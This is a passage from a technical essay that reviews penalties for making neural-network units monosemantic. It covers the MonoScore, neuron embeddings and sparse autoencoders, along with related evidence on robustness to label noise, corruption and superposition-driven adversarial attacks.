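TopK, which isn't a penalty, keeps the 10 per cent of units in each layer with the strongest activation and sets the rest to zero. According to the essay, this makes units compete, so a unit that responds weakly to many things rarely fires. L1 instead lowered all activations and left about 60 per cent of units active, compared with 85 per cent without a penalty. The entropy penalty worked only in a narrow range of strengths. At 100 times the strength in the table, perplexity rose sharply and the units became more polysemantic.

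TopK's lead is less certain than the table suggests. About 35 per cent of its units never fired on the validation text. If the average counts those units as having zero entropy, they could account for the whole 30 per cent reduction. The manual check is more independent, but it covered only 20 units per method, so its figures of 45 and 25 per cent represent nine units and five. Sparse autoencoders trained on the TopK model needed fewer features per input but reconstructed the activations less accurately, which suggests some features were still entangled. The entropy penalty has a different weakness, because it directly optimises the quantity the essay uses to judge it.

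### Uncorrelated units with two meanings

In the clearest result, the correlation penalty reduced the correlation between units by about 40 per cent, as designed, but the units became more polysemantic.

Suppose the features cats, cars, rain and music occur independently of one another. One unit responds to cats and cars, and another to rain and music. Both units are polysemantic, but they activate independently, so their correlation is zero and the penalty has nothing to reduce. Decorrelation prevents two units from carrying the same information but doesn't limit how many features each carries.

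The penalty can also damage units that were already monosemantic. A beak detector and a feather detector are both active for most birds, so their outputs are correlated. Training could lower the penalty by making the beak detector also respond to something unrelated, such as boats, which would weaken the correlation. This may be why polysemanticity rose instead of staying the same, though the essay doesn't test this explanation.

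The result shows that decorrelation alone isn't enough to infer that units are monosemantic; one also has to examine what they respond to. It doesn't directly refute Yan and colleagues, because their penalty reduces similarity between inputs, while this one reduces correlation between units.

### Several concepts in separate ranges

All these comparisons assume that a unit which responds to several concepts is hard to interpret. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, object that the size of the activation may show which concept is present. For example, a unit might output between 40 and 60 for news about sport and between 90 and 110 for news about business. It would count as polysemantic because both topics activate it, but anyone who knows the two ranges could tell the topics apart.

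Measures based on averages have the same problem. This unit has means of 50 and 100, so its entropy over the two classes is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and its class selectivity index is only 0.33. A penalty on either measure would push the network to change a unit that already separates the topics perfectly.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions of a unit's activation for k concepts:

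D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of all the distributions mixed together minus the average entropy of the separate ones. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, as in the example.

They used this score to compare Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, with sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. In the original model, about 38 per cent of the most active units for four parts of speech were common to all four, compared with 18 per cent in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 units. The average D was between 0.31 and 0.41 in the original model, depending on the data set, and between 0.43 and 0.65 in that autoencoder. Units in an ordinary model therefore carry some information in their activation ranges, but the ranges of most units probably overlap a good deal.

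The ranges matter in practice when removing concepts from a model. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one of four news topics from Gemma by setting the units most active for that topic to zero. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points more on that topic than on the others, and perplexity rose by 16.9. When they set those units to zero only while the activation was in its usual range for the topic, the difference in accuracy loss was similar, at 8.1 points, but perplexity rose by only 1.0. Much of what those units did outside that range was evidently useful for other text.

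The objection has limits, because each news article in the test had exactly one topic. An article about the business of sport might make the unit in the example output 75, or 150 if the two responses added up, and neither value lies in a known range. Ranges are easiest to read when concepts rarely occur together, which is also when sharing a unit does a network little harm.

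## Penalising units whose triggering inputs are unlike one another

Some newer penalties compare the inputs that activate a unit and raise the loss if those inputs are dissimilar. They match the definition of a polysemantic unit more closely than penalties based on class selectivity or decorrelation do. They don't require class labels, but the results depend heavily on which measure of similarity researchers choose. Researchers have mostly tried these penalties on sparse autoencoders.

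### What the sparsity term misses

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer in a finished model, computes a longer list of units z from them, and reconstructs x from z. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the K strongest units for each input, and BatchTopK autoencoders apply a similar limit to a whole batch.

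All these versions limit how many units are active, but none compares the inputs that activate the same unit. As in the toy networks, L1 doesn't favour separate units for cats and cars over a shared one. Only the reconstruction error discourages sharing, because each unit adds one fixed direction to x̂, and the same direction rarely suits both cats and cars.

### Comparing inputs through the unit's weights

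Alex Foote adds a direct penalty in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*. If h is the vector of activations that a unit receives and w is its vector of incoming weights, the neuron embedding is

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …, hₙwₙ)

The entries of e add up to the unit's weighted sum, so e shows which parts of the input made the unit fire. Suppose the weights are (1, 0, 0) and two inputs are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The inputs have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, but both neuron embeddings are (1, 0, 0), because the unit responds only to the first entry, which is the same in both inputs.

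Comparing all pairs of inputs would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running average h̄ for each unit. Whenever an input activates the unit, the loss gains the term

1 − cos(h̄ ⊙ w, h ⊙ w)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The new average is then 90 per cent the old one and 10 per cent the current input.

If a unit responds equally often to two features with perpendicular neuron embeddings of the same length, its average embedding lies about halfway between them, and each activation receives a penalty of roughly 0.29. If the second feature accounts for only 2 per cent of the activations, the average penalty falls to about 0.02. The method is therefore weak against rare second meanings, which occur in language models. In GPT-2 small, Foote found a unit whose main behaviour was almost 50 times as common as its secondary one.

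The test of the penalty used a network with 64 hidden units that recognised MNIST digits with 94 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder had 512 units and trained for one epoch. The penalty was off for the first 200 steps, about 40 per cent of the epoch, to let the units settle.

| | Standard autoencoder | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between neuron embeddings of one unit | 0.21 | 0.08 |
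| Largest distance | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Dead units | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Units active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy lost when the reconstruction replaces the layer | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

By the distance measure, units became more monosemantic, even though they fired for more images. Foote suggests that each unit had come to respond to a single but broader feature. One unit, for example, responded to strokes along the middle of the image and made the digits 9, 6 and 4 more likely. The drop in the number of dead units is harder to explain, because the penalty covers only active units, so silencing a unit would lower it.

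The distance can also fall without any gain in interpretability. If a unit has a nonzero weight from only one hidden unit, its neuron embedding always points the same way, and the distance is zero even if that hidden unit is polysemantic. The higher reconstruction error suggests that the autoencoder didn't copy the hidden units, since copying would reconstruct them well. But concentrating the weights on a few hidden units would lower the distance in the same way, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

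### The MonoScore

The MonoScore compares images using a separate, frozen network. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it to evaluate autoencoders. An image encoder turns each image into a vector of length 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m. The score of a unit is

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

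where both sums run over all pairs of different images and aₙ is the unit's activation for image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The formula in the 2025 paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give any rarely active unit a score near zero. The paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the code probably uses the version above.)

Suppose two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and a car picture has a similarity of 0.1 to each. A unit that responds fully to all three pictures has a score of 0.33. The score rises to 0.45 if the unit's response to the car is halved, and to 0.8 if the unit doesn't respond to the car at all.

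Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by asking 71 people which of two sets of images was more consistent. The majority agreed with the MonoScore in 79 per cent of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 94 per cent when the two scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 56 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, so small improvements in the score are a poor guide to what people see as more consistent.

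Even without an extra penalty, sparse autoencoders score much higher than the layers they reconstruct. In CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best unit of an autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer.

### Making the score cheap enough to train on

Computed pair by pair, the MonoScore is too slow for training, since 65,536 images form about 2.1 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to compute exactly the same number in one pass. With hₙ as the encoder's vector for image n, the sum in the numerator is

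½ (‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²)

This works because the squared length of the weighted sum includes each pair of images twice and each image paired with itself once. Subtracting Σaₙ² removes the self-comparisons, and halving the result leaves each pair once. The denominator is ½((Σaₙ)² − Σaₙ²) for the same reason. The algorithm therefore needs only three running sums per unit. For 65,536 images, computing the score took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

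The training loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ (1 − average MS of the active units)

with the score computed on each batch. For one autoencoder, this increased the time per epoch from 6.8 to 7.1 seconds, whereas the pairwise calculation would have increased it to nearly 19 minutes.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder, each with 8,192 units, on features from CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer (ViT). The penalty raised the mean MonoScore in nearly all combinations. With BatchTopK and CLIP, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell by less than one percentage point. The supervised ViT had the largest gain (from 0.25 to 0.65 with BatchTopK on ImageNet) but also the largest loss in reconstruction.

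Much of the improvement seems to come from weak activations. Without the penalty, one unit responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but it also responded more weakly to sport and food. With the penalty, the unit with the same number responded mostly to bears at every activation strength.

A unit that fires for fewer than two images in a batch has no score and drops out of the average. Silencing the worst units therefore improves the average as much as making their triggering inputs more alike might. In BatchTopK autoencoders, stronger penalties pushed the lowest-ranked CLIP units to a score of zero. At the highest strength, nearly 40 per cent of units scored zero with SigLIP2, but hardly any did with the supervised ViT.

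### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers with the penalty, at four strengths between 0.03 and 0.10. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | No penalty | Lowest and highest with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.34 | 80.25 to 80.93 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26 | 98.37 to 98.43 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05 | 88.12 to 88.29 |
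| CLIP, ImageNet | 78.45 | 78.34 to 78.52 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 98.09 | 98.00 to 98.20 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 88.04 | 88.32 to 88.47 |

The accuracy gains are less consistent than the paper claims. In seven of the 24 penalised runs, accuracy was lower than without the penalty. The largest gain, 0.6 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, appeared only at the highest penalty strength, and the other three strengths slightly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalised networks classified at most 17 more images correctly out of 10,000. The results suggest that the penalty does no harm at these strengths, but not that it reliably improves accuracy.

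These results also don't show what happens when a whole network is made monosemantic. When the penalty acted on the network's own last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore added a linear layer just before the classification head and penalised only that layer. One unit in it responded to 73 images, compared with 2,837 for a unit of the same rank without the penalty. The earlier layers, however, could be as polysemantic as before. Limiting the penalty to one layer may also be why accuracy was better preserved than when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity throughout a network.

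### When the training score is also the test

If the MonoScore improves when a network is trained on it, that mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The score is a proxy for how monosemantic the units are, and training can exploit any gap between the two. For example, if the encoder places all pictures with a white background close together, a unit that responds to both cups and cars on white backgrounds could score well. The lower distances in the neuron-embedding experiment have the same weakness. The only other evidence from that experiment is Foote's tentative impression that the units had become easier to interpret.

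A unit's MonoScore depends heavily on the encoder used to compare images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A unit that fired at random would have about that MonoScore, so a score of 0.5 could be no better than chance with CLIP but far above chance with DINOv3. Two autoencoders are easier to compare when they are scored with the same encoder, because both scores are inflated.

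Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. Each image is described by the set of autoencoder units it activates. For two images, the score divides the number of units active for both by the number active for at least one, then averages this over pairs of images that activate the unit being scored. One unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05. Its MonoScore was about 0.3, higher than the MonoScore of a unit that responded to islands and musical instruments. The new score can also be misleading, because if many units respond to both cats and cars, a cat picture and a car picture activate the same units and count as similar.

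Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues separately measured class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. The averages on ImageNet, without and with the penalty, were as follows.

| Features | BatchTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.14 → 0.46 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 0.002 → 0.007 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.08 |
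| Supervised ViT | 0.15 → 0.72 | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.61 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

Purity rose in all 12 cases, which is the best evidence that the penalty improves more than its own score. However, classes aren't features, so a good wheel detector would have low purity. The average can also hide very active units that remain mixed. If a TopK autoencoder activates 64 of its 8,192 units per image, each unit fires on about 390 of the 50,000 test images on average. Each class has only 50 test images, so a unit that fires that often can't have a purity above 0.13. An average purity of 0.43 is possible only if many units fire much less often and others fire much more often, with low purity.

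In Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, an independent check partly contradicts the training score. Their concept diversity regulariser starts from a list of concept words, each with a text vector from CLIP. Every unit also gets a vector, a weighted average of the text vectors in which the words that best match its activations count most. The penalty is

d = average over concepts of (distance from the concept's vector to the nearest unit's vector)

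The penalty encourages the layer to have at least one unit near each concept, but doesn't require every unit to have only one meaning. The experiments applied it to the last block of two networks trained to recognise types of places.

| | Accuracy | Interpretable units | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 47.5% | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with the penalty | 48.3% | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 49.1% | 544 | 0.31 |
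| ResNet-50, with the penalty | 49.3% | 361 | 0.27 |

A unit counts as interpretable if it matches some concept well enough. Khan and colleagues measured this on images they hadn't used in training, although with the same kind of automatic matching. In ResNet-50, the penalty improved d but reduced the number of interpretable units by a third, so a better training score doesn't guarantee more interpretable units. The accuracy gain for ResNet-50 was smaller than the variation between ordinary runs.

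### Why joint units can be efficient

Making units monosemantic would involve a tradeoff even with a better measure. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello analyse this tradeoff in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. The rate is the average number of active units per input, the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error, and polysemanticity is how far each unit's direction is from the nearest true feature.

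The simplest case has three features and two units. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs contain a beak and feathers, 1 per cent only a beak, 1 per cent only feathers, and 5 per cent only a boat. The rest are empty. Missing a feature, or including one that isn't there, adds 1 to the error.

| What the two units represent | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers; boats | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Beaks; feathers | 0.05 | 0.22 |
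| Beak and feathers together; boats | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The joint unit makes the autoencoder both more accurate and sparser. This mixing is the best solution to the training problem, unlike the chance collisions in toy networks. For the two monosemantic autoencoders, distortion and rate add up to 0.27, the average number of features per input. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the sum equals this average for every monosemantic autoencoder in their model, so such an autoencoder can reduce its error only by activating more units.

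In this example, replacing the feather unit in the first row with the joint unit helps if more than half of the inputs with feathers also have a beak. If the two features were independent, this would require beaks in more than half of all inputs. When the features are rare, this merger therefore helps only if they are correlated, although in general it is enough that features often occur together.

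Mencattini and colleagues also trained small TopK autoencoders on artificial data with 20 known features, using polysemanticity penalties of various strengths. As predicted, more monosemantic autoencoders had a higher error or used more units. In general, though, the theory shows only that requiring monosemantic units can't improve the best possible result, and for some data the requirement doesn't worsen it either. The exact formulas assume that features are perpendicular and either on or off.

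The similarity penalties may do little to separate beaks from feathers in the joint unit. The inputs that activate it are all birds with both features, so their image vectors and neuron embeddings will probably be alike. Most people would call the unit a bird detector and consider it monosemantic. The penalties target units like the one in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars, which rarely occur together. The harm from separating beaks and feathers in the theory therefore doesn't directly predict the harm from removing units like that one.

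### A test that most measures fail

The true features of real models are unknown, so Mencattini and colleagues derived a test for measures meant to track polysemanticity. If one autoencoder has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, the theory suggests it should be more polysemantic. The test counts how often a measure ranks such a pair in the opposite order. A perfect measure would never do so, and a random one would do so half the time.

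They applied the test to nine common measures on autoencoders for Gemma, a language model. AutoInterp, which uses a language model as judge, got 89 per cent of the pairs wrong for TopK autoencoders. Only three measures both beat chance and showed the predicted overall trend, which was weak in each case. Sparse probing got 35 per cent of the pairs wrong, a measure of how often one feature splits across several units got 44 per cent wrong, and Absorption got 48 per cent wrong. No measure showed the predicted trend for ReLU autoencoders.

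These figures make the test look more decisive than it is. The theory describes the most monosemantic autoencoder possible at a given rate and distortion, but the test compares individual trained autoencoders. A better-trained or wider autoencoder could improve on rate, distortion and monosemanticity at once, and an accurate measure would then fail the test. Failing is therefore a reason for caution about a measure, but it doesn't prove that the measure is useless.

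That caution applies to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which gives more weight to reconstructing features whose activations vary a lot, on the assumption that high variance indicates a monosemantic feature. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 per cent on average. The result isn't circular, because the score isn't part of the training loss, but the score is of the same kind as AutoInterp, which did worst in the test.

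## Noise, scarce data and adversarial inputs

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from clean test images and correct training labels. In practice, photographs may be blurred, labels may be wrong, and someone may alter an input to cause a mistake. Less polysemantic features can help in these conditions even when they don't improve accuracy on clean data, although fewer meanings per unit may not be the reason.

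### Monosemantic features without a penalty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, argue that monosemantic features are more robust than polysemantic ones. Their baseline is a ResNet-18 trained without labels by contrastive learning, which pulls together the activation vectors of two altered copies of an image and pushes other images away. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its outputs. They get more monosemantic features in two ways:

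- *Non-negative contrastive learning* adds a ReLU to the network's outputs during the same training. Two vectors without negative entries are at right angles only if no unit is active in both, so dissimilar images have to activate different units.
- A *sparse autoencoder*, trained on the finished network, rewrites the outputs as 2,048 units and keeps the strongest 256 for each image.

Neither method adds a polysemanticity penalty to the loss. The ReLU constrains the network during training, and the autoencoder changes the features afterwards.

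Zhang and colleagues measure monosemanticity by class purity, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, average purity was 1.0 per cent for the ordinary features, 7.2 for the autoencoder and 12.3 for the ReLU features. The ordinary features' score is the lowest possible with 100 equally common classes. Their values can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, so nearly every image probably counts as activating every unit, whatever the unit responds to. Even the ReLU units are monosemantic only by comparison, since most of the images that activate them come from outside their main class.

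### Training on wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to label noise by changing a share of the training labels to random other classes, then testing the classifier on correct labels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
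| 30% | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

When errors are spread evenly across 100 classes, a classifier can still learn from training labels of which 90 per cent are wrong, because the correct label is still the most common one in each class. For example, 10 per cent of boathouse pictures keep their correct label, while each of the 99 wrong labels applies to only about 0.9 per cent.

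The results on CIFAR-100 were similar but less consistent. With 90 per cent wrong labels, accuracy was 35.4 per cent for the ordinary features, 38.0 for the autoencoder and 45.0 for the ReLU features. With correct labels, the ReLU features were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

### Noisy pictures and fewer examples

The gains were smaller when the training data were clean and the test pictures were unusual.

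| Test pictures | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Strong uniform noise | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Pictures with altered style | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The ordering is the same in every row, but the autoencoder never gains more than two points.

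For scarce data, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on part of ImageNet-100, with or without a ReLU before the classifier.

| Share of training images | Training accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, ReLU | Validation accuracy, ordinary | Validation accuracy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| 50% | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
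| 100% | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

The ReLU lowered training accuracy and raised validation accuracy, so it reduced overfitting. It helped most with the least data. But 10 per cent of ImageNet-100 is still about 130 images per class, far more than in the extremely small training sets for which BEAN's developers reported a gain.

### Worse on clean data, better under noise

A representation can lose accuracy on an ordinary test and still do better under noise. Zhang and colleagues showed this by varying how many of an autoencoder's units stay active for each image.

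| Active units | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |

Compared with using no autoencoder, keeping only 64 units lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with correct labels and by 0.8 points with 30 per cent wrong labels. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points with 60 per cent wrong labels and by 11.4 points with 90 per cent.

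This is probably because setting most units to zero has two opposite effects. It discards information, which lowers accuracy however good the labels are. But it also gives the classifier fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the wrong labels, which matters more as the number of wrong labels grows. A sparsity penalty could have the same two effects, in which case a test with clean data would show only the loss of accuracy.

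### The proposed explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic features make the separation between classes more robust to noise. In classifiers trained with 90 per cent wrong labels, they found that the most active unit for an image was more class-specific when the classifier got the image right. This correlation fits their explanation but does not prove it.

They also analyse a toy case with two features, x₁ and x₂, and one unit. Each feature is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the label depends on which is larger. The monosemantic unit outputs x₁, and the polysemantic one outputs x₁ − x₂. Their measure of how well a unit separates the classes is

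J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's output for each class. With correct labels, J is 10.2 for the polysemantic unit and 6.2 for the monosemantic one. Once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic unit has the higher J.

This result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a unit's output doubles the numerator of J and quadruples the denominator, so J halves even though the classes are just as easy to separate. Squaring the numerator removes this dependence, and the polysemantic unit then scores higher than the monosemantic one whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, for example, the scores are 0.78 and 0.43. This is expected, because the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct label exactly. The proof therefore doesn't explain the robustness gains.

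A larger simulation, with 40 features and 20 dimensions, supports the claim somewhat better. The monosemantic representation kept only half of the features, so it was less accurate on clean data (50 against 58 per cent). But it was more accurate when 90 per cent of the labels were wrong (31 against 26 per cent) and when the inputs were noisy (19 against 16 per cent).

### Training, choice of features or sparsity

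There was no polysemanticity penalty, so the gains can't come from one. They also don't require a change in training. With 90 per cent of the labels wrong and a frozen network, the autoencoder achieved most of the ReLU's gain on ImageNet-100, but only about a quarter of it on CIFAR-100.

The choice of layer mattered more than the ReLU. Contrastive learning adds two layers, called a projector, at the end of the network, and researchers often discard them after training. Zhang and colleagues took their features from after the projector. With 90 per cent wrong labels, ordinary features reached 34.4 per cent accuracy after the projector and 9.7 per cent before it. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the features after the projector were as polysemantic as possible, so something other than monosemantic units can make features robust to wrong labels. With correct labels, the features before the projector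 were slightly better.

Sparsity alone might explain the rest. The experiments have no control with equally sparse but more polysemantic features, so they can't separate the two properties. The same problem affects the test on Llama 2, a language model, which measured monosemanticity only by the share of zeros. This test compared ordinary LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, with a sparse version. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, a safety classifier's average score for harmful content rose from 4.8 to 7.9 with ordinary LoRA but fell to 3.5 with the sparse version. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two versions scored almost the same (6.1 and 6.0).

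### Class selectivity under corruption and attack

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did use a penalty, and found the opposite relation for corrupted pictures. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, they added the class selectivity index to the loss as before, then tested the networks on pictures with noise, altered contrast and other natural corruptions.

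Penalising selectivity at α = −2.0 raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures to 17 per cent, from 13.5 per cent without the term. This increase of about a quarter was proportionally far larger than the small gain on ordinary pictures. Accuracy improved on all 15 types of corruption for ResNet18, on 14 of 15 for ResNet50, and on 14 of 19 for ResNet20 in a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity had little effect on ResNet18 up to α = 1.0 and reduced its accuracy beyond that.

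The result was the reverse for adversarial attacks, which use the gradient of the loss to change each pixel slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, in one step or many small ones. Under strong attacks, the more selective networks were generally more accurate. This might only have been because selectivity made their gradients less useful to the attacker, so Leavitt and Morcos also created attacks on ordinary networks and used them on the selective ones. The selective networks still resisted strong attacks better, so less useful gradients don't fully explain the result.

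The relation also held in the other direction. Training on adversarial images made units more selective, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, made them less selective.

### Why dimensionality matters

Leavitt and Morcos explain the tradeoff partly through dimensionality, the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. They measured it as the number of directions that account for 95 per cent of the variance, divided by the number of units. In the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20, less selective networks had higher dimensionality. They also measured the dimensionality of the change in activations caused by altering a picture. In early layers, this dimensionality was much higher for attacks than for natural corruptions, and highest in networks with low selectivity.

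Spreading information over many units can protect against noise but not against attacks. Suppose the next layer averages 100 units. If independent noise shifts each unit by about 1, most of the shifts cancel and the average moves by about 0.1. An attacker who shifts all the units by 1 in the same direction moves the average by 1. Units in less selective networks also responded more strongly and more consistently to small pixel changes, which makes a coordinated shift easier.

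The explanation is plausible, but Leavitt and Morcos didn't change dimensionality independently of selectivity. The attack in this analysis was also weak, because its 40 steps of 0.0001 could change a pixel by at most about a sixteenth of the permitted amount.

Leavitt and Morcos's results on corrupted images seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose more class-specific features did better. One possible reason is that Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every hidden layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues enforced sparsity only at the output, on the features their linear classifiers used. A network might benefit from shared features in early layers and more specialised ones at the end, but neither group tested this combination.

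### How overlapping features help an attacker

Superposition is a more specific explanation of adversarial vulnerability. If features have overlapping directions, small changes to several unrelated features can add up to a large change in the one an attacker is targeting.

Suppose a network has two units for four classes. The first unit computes the evidence for cats minus the evidence for cars, and the second computes the evidence for dogs minus the evidence for planes. Each unit's output counts positively toward the score of its first class and negatively toward the score of its second.

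| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before the attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score after the attack | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

The attack changes each piece of evidence by only 0.06. Cats still have the most evidence, but dogs now have the highest score. With a separate unit for each class, the scores would equal the evidence, so an attacker would have to give dogs the most evidence to make the network choose dogs.

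Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in the best-controlled experiment so far. The correct class was the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recalculate it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct class. They controlled superposition by passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

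When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any tested size. When it was narrower, attacks succeeded and closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). Adding classes at a fixed width steadily reduced accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class's direction at right angles to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. These controls are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability.

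Similar patterns appeared in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer near the end of a vision transformer and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks exploit overlaps when they exist, but other weaknesses may matter more in ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

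### What this implies for penalties

Making units monosemantic doesn't necessarily make a network harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. If a penalty only rotated perpendicular or overlapping features to align them better with the units, the units could become easier to interpret while the network stayed just as vulnerable. To help against this kind of attack, the penalty has to reduce the overlap between features.

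Some regularisers may increase the overlap between features. In a vision transformer without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of directions that explained 95 per cent of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Low dimensionality therefore does not protect a network by itself, even though it accompanied resistance to attacks in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. A layer with few dimensions can still avoid overlap if it represents few features.

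Training on adversarial examples can reduce superposition, but it may do so by removing features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduces the toy result and shows that adversarially trained networks drop more features at every tested level of sparsity.

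The effect of training on attacked inputs also seems to depend on a network's capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that, in networks ranging from a single layer to ResNet-18, this training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it as capacity grew. This fits the capacity account of toy networks, since only a wide enough layer can avoid overlap without dropping features.
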